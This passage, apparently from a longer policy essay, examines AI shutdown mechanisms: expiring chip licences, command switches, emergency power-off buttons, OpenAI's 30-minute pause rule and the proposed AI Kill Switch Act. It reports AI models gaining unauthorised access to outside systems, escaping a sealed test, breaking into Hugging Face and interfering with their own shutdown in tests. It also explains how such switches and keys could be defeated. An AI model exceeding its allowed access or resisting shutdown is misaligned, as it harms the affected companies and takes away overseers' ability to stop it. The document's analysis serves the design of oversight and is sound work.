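The case against physical triggers is strong where the harm comes from what a model says or does. Unlike a boiler plate, a machine in a data centre need not overheat, draw more power or send more data before a model breaks into somebody else's computer. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted that Anthropic had found them by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Power or temperature readings would probably not have picked out those incidents.

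Yet a physical trigger could have responded to internet traffic instead. The tests should have had no internet access, and the models got it only because an outside testing company made a configuration mistake. A sealed test normally sends no traffic to the internet, so any traffic is a warning. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to allow a single outside connection, to the model itself. A small separate device that passed only this traffic and cut the connection on anything else could have stopped the models at their first attempt, without any information about what they were doing or why.

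A hardware cutoff would be more trustworthy than software isolation alone. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Models can't use such a flaw to escape if there is no cable to the outside, but a filter that lets some traffic through can have flaws of its own.

A boilermaker can widen the margin between normal operation and the cutoff by choosing an alloy with a higher melting point, and a data-centre operator can widen it by reducing the outbound traffic that normal work requires. A public service has almost no margin, an internal research model can have a wide one, and in a sealed test any outside traffic is abnormal. This is a good reason to keep the most dangerous models and tests in places where little data has to leave, and to put hardware limits there first.

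A trip on outside traffic doesn't work for an agent that needs the internet to do its job. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there. The trip would have prevented the test altogether. Only a person or a learned monitor could have distinguished the unauthorised actions from the ones the testers wanted.

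## Off-switches for AI chips and data centres, and who triggers them

Once a person or a monitor has decided that a model should stop, two kinds of switch can shut down its chips. A command switch lets the chips run until it receives an order to stop them, while a licence switch stops them unless somebody keeps renewing their permission to run. If the connection fails, chips with a command switch keep running and chips with a licence switch eventually stop, so only the licence switch follows the logic of de-energise-to-trip wiring.

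| Shutdown path | What starts it | What it stops | If contact is lost | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security blocks inside the chip | A licence running out | One chip | The chip stops when its allowance is used up | As a design |
| Offline licensing in firmware | A licence running out | One chip | The chip stops when its licence is used up | As a design |
| Interlock on the data path | Work that breaks an agreed rule | Data entering or leaving the chip | Data should stop flowing | As a design |
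| Switch triggered by an outside monitor | A coded command | One chip | The chip keeps running | In simulated chip designs |
| Emergency power-off button | A person | Everything in a room | The room often stays on | Yes, widely |
| Company shutdown procedure | An alert, then a person | A task, a training run or a service | The work keeps running | Yes |

### Licences that run out

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout each AI chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition or routing a data packet, and performs it only while it has usage allowance left. The allowance is zero when the chip powers up, and each operation uses one unit. To get more, the block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises the chip's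 use. The authoriser signs the number with a private key to create a licence, and the block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring. Each request uses a new number, so an old licence can't be reused.

The allowance counts operations rather than hours, so it has no timer for an attacker to slow down. A chip with enough allowance for a day at full load would last two days at half load but do the same amount of computing.

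The blocks come close to category D on the IAEA's scale, as some probe cutoffs do, because losing power or contact leads to a shutdown. They are not strictly passive, since checking a signature takes powered electronics. A fault that topped up the allowance without a licence would be dangerous, and normal operation would not reveal it.

Petrie uses so many blocks to make an attack harder. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits beside them, rather than break a single lock. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an Nvidia H100.

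The same arrangement makes spurious trips more likely, because one block that locks by mistake can spoil the whole chip's results. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of locking by mistake in a year, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have a 1 percent chance of failing this way, and a site with 100,000 chips would lose about 1,000 a year. Petrie expects the methods chipmakers already use for other components to control this risk.

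Lost contact would also stop legitimate work. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to give owners time to restore contact by satellite or bring in licences on a storage drive. A power cut is harder to plan for because it resets every allowance to zero. A site that lost both power and its outside connection could not restart until someone had carried the new random numbers out on a drive and brought licences back.

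Licence requests also add to the data leaving the site. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes per request, roughly what one chip with several hundred blocks would send. If 100,000 chips each needed a daily licence, their requests would total a gigabyte a day, slightly more than a cap of 10 kilobytes a second would allow. The requests also contain random numbers, which look just like encrypted data, so an inspector would struggle to tell a request from an encrypted piece of a stolen model.

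Even if chips ran on licences that expire, a person would still have to trigger a shutdown. Petrie's worked example has a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, or 2 billion licences a day. Only software could approve that many, and it would keep approving them until a person told it to stop. The chips would then stop only when their current licences expired, so the shutdown would be slow, but it would work even on a chip nobody can reach. Petrie chose this design because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded place with no internet connection.

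### Quicker routes to a hardware switch

Petrie and Aarne estimated that adding hardware to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. If manufacturers began work in December 2026, the new chips would displace the old ones some time between mid-2030 and late 2034.

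Offline licensing, the forerunner of the security blocks, would avoid most of that wait by putting the check in firmware, the low-level code that runs on the chip. The chip would not work without an unused licence from a regulator. Nvidia's H100 appears to have the features this needs. It runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and it can block a return to an older version. Existing chips with these features could perhaps have such a switch within a year of a decision to build it. But an attacker with the right equipment would need to defeat only one mechanism, so Petrie proposed using thousands.

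Petrie and Aarne propose a more ambitious interlock in their plans for flexHEG, the tamper-proof hardware for AI chips. A separate "guarantee processor" sits on the accelerator's data path, checks the work against rules the parties have agreed on, and can block it. A security block only counts operations, but the guarantee processor could, for example, add up the calculations in a training run spread over many accelerators. It would not have to rely on the accelerator to report its own activity. Petrie and Aarne suggest building it by modifying the network card, which another company might be able to do without the accelerator maker's help.

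If all data has to pass through the guarantee processor, a failure of that processor should cut off the accelerator. An engineer who added a bypass for maintenance would remove that protection, much as a jumper wire does on a boiler. Petrie and Aarne wanted the hardware ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres planned for this decade, but in 2025 they were still describing a research programme.

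### Commands and buttons

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, describes a command switch in which a trusted outside monitor sends a coded 64-byte message. A circuit on the chip scans data on its way to memory, detects the message, and checks it with a stored secret key and a counter that rejects repeats. If the message is valid, the circuit disables or slows the chip. The circuit is invisible to both the operating system and the model. Forzani tested the design in hardware-description code for two graphics processors, and the check took about 1,376 clock cycles, or 1.4 microseconds at 1 GHz.

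Any delay would therefore come from the monitor or the connection. If either fails, the message never arrives and the chip keeps running, so this is an active device. Forzani also tried to disguise the message as ordinary sentences, but recovering it then takes a full run of a language model, so shutdown depends on that model working. Statistical analysis could also still detect the sentences. It would probably be better to add a regular "all OK" signal and stop the chip when either the command arrives or the signal disappears.

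The emergency power-off button, which is much older than AI, cuts the electricity to every machine in a computer room and usually to the air conditioning. The US National Electrical Code requires such a disconnect in rooms that use its relaxed wiring rules for computers, mainly to protect firefighters from live equipment. It must also disconnect the backup batteries, which would otherwise keep the machines running.

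Designers traditionally put the emergency power-off button beside the exit, where people have mistaken it for the door release. Others have knocked it while moving equipment or set it off during maintenance. These anecdotes don't give a rate, but operators took the problem seriously enough to add covers and signs, and some wire their rooms to the ordinary rules so that they don't need the button. Suppose that a site has an accidental press once in 20 years and a real need for the button once in 500 years. Then 25 out of 26 presses would be accidents, and removing the button would prevent most of its shutdowns with little loss of protection.

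Many of these buttons work through a shunt trip, a coil that needs current to open the circuit breaker. If its wiring breaks, the button does nothing, and nobody finds out until someone presses it. An undervoltage release instead opens the breaker when the current to the release stops. This makes it fail-safe if a wire breaks, but a brief dip in the control supply can black out the room. Neither version counts as passive, because the IAEA's category D excludes anything that a person has to start.

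The button is also a poor way to stop a model, because it shuts down everything in one room, including unrelated work, but doesn't affect computers in other buildings. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull.

Software switches are more selective. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells one called Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios, an operator can use it to halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. The model behind the agent can keep running. This is a sensible way to keep an agent out of a company's own systems, but the customer can't revoke a password that someone else issued.

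### Thirty minutes to decide

In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates, which allow a rare comparison of how quickly an AI system and the people responsible for it acted.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Models first reach the internet without permission |
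| 27 June | OpenAI's security systems flag suspicious activity |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage |
| 11 July | Models break into Hugging Face |
| 12 July | Models have extensive access to Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |

The models gained extensive access about a day after breaking in, and OpenAI began stopping the tests a week later. Casar (2026) is the source for the 27 June alert, and wrote to OpenAI that it had let the tests continue after both early warnings. OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams noticed some of the activity in late May, but says the leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant it was. The fusible plugs on *Princess Alexandra* had also melted hours before anybody reacted.

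OpenAI has since connected its monitors to automatic alerts that page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI published this rule on 26 August and replied to questions from members of Congress five days later. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* reports that the company was also working on shutdown that needs no human action. Casar called the reply insufficient, partly because it did not include logs of the incident.

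Half an hour would probably have been quick enough. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, so a 30-minute check would have used about 2 percent of the warning time. Almost all the delay in July came before anyone had a decision to make, or after a warning that nobody followed up.

Whether the people on call have time to stop the theft of a model depends on the speed of the connection. With outbound data capped at 4 MB/s, about 7 gigabytes could leave in half an hour, which is less than 1 percent of a one-terabyte model. An ordinary 10-gigabit connection without a cap could carry the whole file in about 13 minutes. A slow link gives people time to think, as a good depth of water over the crown sheet does for a locomotive crew. No comparable delay is available for a page of dangerous instructions, which would be gone before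 anyone was paged.

OpenAI's rule sensibly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry on, but the activity continues if nobody answers the page. A timer could pause the run after 30 minutes unless a responder cancelled the countdown, and this would work without any understanding of the model.

OpenAI could also pause first and investigate afterwards. With one severe alert a week and half an hour to check each, the pauses would take up 26 hours a year, or 0.3 percent of the running time. With one alert an hour, they would take up half the running time, and people would soon find a way to avoid them.

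OpenAI is also setting clearer rules about who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. The restart deserves as much attention as the stop, because a manual reset on a boiler achieves little if the person who presses the button doesn't know why the boiler tripped. After the outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing without understanding what had happened in it. It finished the rebuild on 8 July, and by its own timeline models had regained access to the internet the same day.

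### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced H.R. 9917, a bill on emergency shutdown. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules for the largest AI companies. The companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a system from answering requests, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. The bill does not specify whether they do this with hardware or software.

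The department could order a shutdown only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred and then consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill sets no time limit for these steps. Ten deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended behaviour would count as a covered incident. So would interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, concealment from a monitor, or the pursuit of a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. Had the bill been law in July and covered the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could have reported it as late as 4 August.

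These times are far too long for the order to work as a trip. The order is closer to a boiler inspector's power to close an unsafe plant, which is useful when a danger persists and the owner won't act. The appeal procedure suits that purpose because the order would stay in force during an appeal. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. If the department failed to answer within five days, that would count as a refusal and the system would stay off.

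A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company earning $500 million a year, but only 15 percent for one earning $50 billion. For the biggest companies, the more serious threat would be that the department could refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could take them to court.

The department would check by audit or inspection that a company had carried out an order, but the bill does not require a proof test beforehand. The department could add drills when it writes its rules, and it should, because otherwise the first full test of a company's shutdown capability may come during an emergency. The department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system down or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version, and the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

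Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not have covered the break-in that prompted it. The bill's definition of an incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began in a test. The main model involved was also unreleased, while the bill covers systems that a company offers to others. However, the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which hardly describes another company's servers, and OpenAI says that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also played a smaller part. A court might accept those arguments for coverage, but clearer wording would be safer.

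The revenue threshold could leave a wider gap. The bill covers a company if it earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means a particular model, the bill would not cover a new model, however capable, until at least the January after its release. The department could close this gap too, since the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after that.

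At the end of November 2026 the bill was in the House Committee on Homeland Security. Lieu, the newly elected House Democratic caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before new members arrived in January. A separate Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, had already stalled. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats. Rand Paul blocked it, as Touchberry (2026) reported in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*.

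Governments already have some power to restrict a model without such a law. In June 2026 the US administration used export controls to limit access to advanced AI, then eased the limits for trusted partners on 26 June and lifted them four days later. In a letter published by Sen. Gillibrand's office (2026), senators accepted that the security concerns may have been real but warned that "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable" decisions can do harm. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to require a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market, according to The Next Web (2026). Lieu's bill would at least set out who decides and how a company can appeal.

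### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia, whose chips would have to carry most of these switches, opposes them. In an August 2025 blog post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a switch built into a chip is a permanent weakness outside the owner's control, which hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s that gave the government a backdoor and turned out to have security flaws. He accepted remote locking on phones because the owner chooses to use it. The post appeared within days of Chinese regulators summoning Nvidia over suspected backdoors in one of its chips, so the company also had sales to protect.

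The security argument is strongest against command switches, because anyone who stole the key to a switch like Forzani's could turn off every chip that shared it. A thief who stole the private key in Petrie's design could instead issue unlimited licences and keep chips running. To stop the chips, an attacker would have to destroy the keys or cut off the supply of licences, and licences that last for days leave time to respond to a cut in supply.

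Petrie suggests protecting the keys against destruction by storing encrypted backups in several places. The main defence against theft is to divide control of the keys among several parties. Suppose five organisations each hold a key, any three can issue a licence together, and each has a 1 percent chance of having its key stolen. The chance that a thief gets three is about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a single key. Dividing the keys would also help against loss, since the chips would lock for good only if three of the five disappeared. This assumes that thefts and losses are unrelated, but organisations that kept their keys in the same model of secure hardware would share its flaws.

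Nvidia already signs the firmware for its own chips, so it guards keys whose theft would be very serious. This weakens the claim that a switch would introduce a new kind of danger. A switch would still reduce owners' control, because they can usually choose when to install new firmware but could not ignore an expired licence.

To address the fear of backdoors, Petrie and Aarne want outsiders to be able to read the guarantee processor's design and verify that the finished hardware matches it. Petrie suggests taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for changes. Inspectors with enough access could reassure a suspicious buyer about what the hardware does.

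They could not show the buyer how the people holding the keys will behave, and I think this is the hardest part of the objection to answer.

A foreign hospital that ran on licensed chips would depend on the goodwill of whoever approved the licences, and that could change quickly, as the export controls of June 2026 did when they were imposed and lifted within weeks. Giving some of the five keys to other countries would reduce this dependence. With a threshold of three signatures, at least three holders would have to refuse to sign to stop the chips.

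### Copies on other machines

A company's shutdown procedure works only on machines the company controls, so it can't stop a stolen copy of its model running elsewhere. Many developers also publish their models' weights, and a legal order to withdraw such a model would not delete the copies people have already downloaded.

Lieu's bill largely does not address this problem. It applies to companies that run a large system and offer it to others as a service, so it would probably not cover a developer that only published the weights. In a television interview in August, Lieu argued for the bill by pointing to closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. His office quotes the interview in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

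Chip licences could reach further, because a chip that required a licence would not run any model without one, wherever the chip was. But they would work only if nearly every advanced chip required one. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank that proposed licensed chips in 2024, said the countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate, according to Axios. Chips sold before the requirement began would keep running without licences for as long as they lasted.

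Petrie's design is meant to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, enough to train a large model, whereas a stolen copy of a model might need only a single server with eight chips. The security block also cannot identify which model its chip is running. If a thief rented licensed chips from a cloud company under a false name, the licences would be renewed along with everyone else's. Petrie leaves licences tied to particular models for future work.

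### Neglect and opposition

Trevithick designed his lead plug to protect a boiler when a careless attendant let the water run low. Low water is no more likely on days when the plug is faulty, and the usual reliability calculation assumes this independence. A cutoff that is bypassed for three days a year will miss less than 1 percent of low-water events, but an opponent who knows which three days can act only then and defeat it every time.

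Most of the people who defeated boiler protections had no wish to cause an explosion. The man who sat on the safety valve of the *Best Friend of Charleston* wanted quiet, and whoever plastered over a leaking plug wanted to keep the boiler running. Putting the valve in a locked box was a reasonable defence against such people, who would usually give up if tampering was inconvenient, but someone who wants the protection to fail will look for another way to defeat it.

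Petrie plans mainly for a secret billion-dollar project with expert engineers and, in the harder case, a state that possesses the chips. Thousands of blocks make sense against such opponents, but one stolen key would defeat every block that accepts it. Petrie therefore wants each chip to mix several block designs, including some that use no cryptography.

A model, if it is an opponent at all, poses a different threat from someone with physical access to the chip. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests. A model can't cut into a chip, but it may be able to reach the software that requests licences, or the people who approve them. A switch's resistance to drills and lasers therefore matters less than whether the model can reach any software able to change the switch. A relay on the outside network line, with its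 own power supply and a reset button that someone has to press in person, would pass that test using parts any electrician can buy. It would not stop a thief from using a stolen server elsewhere.
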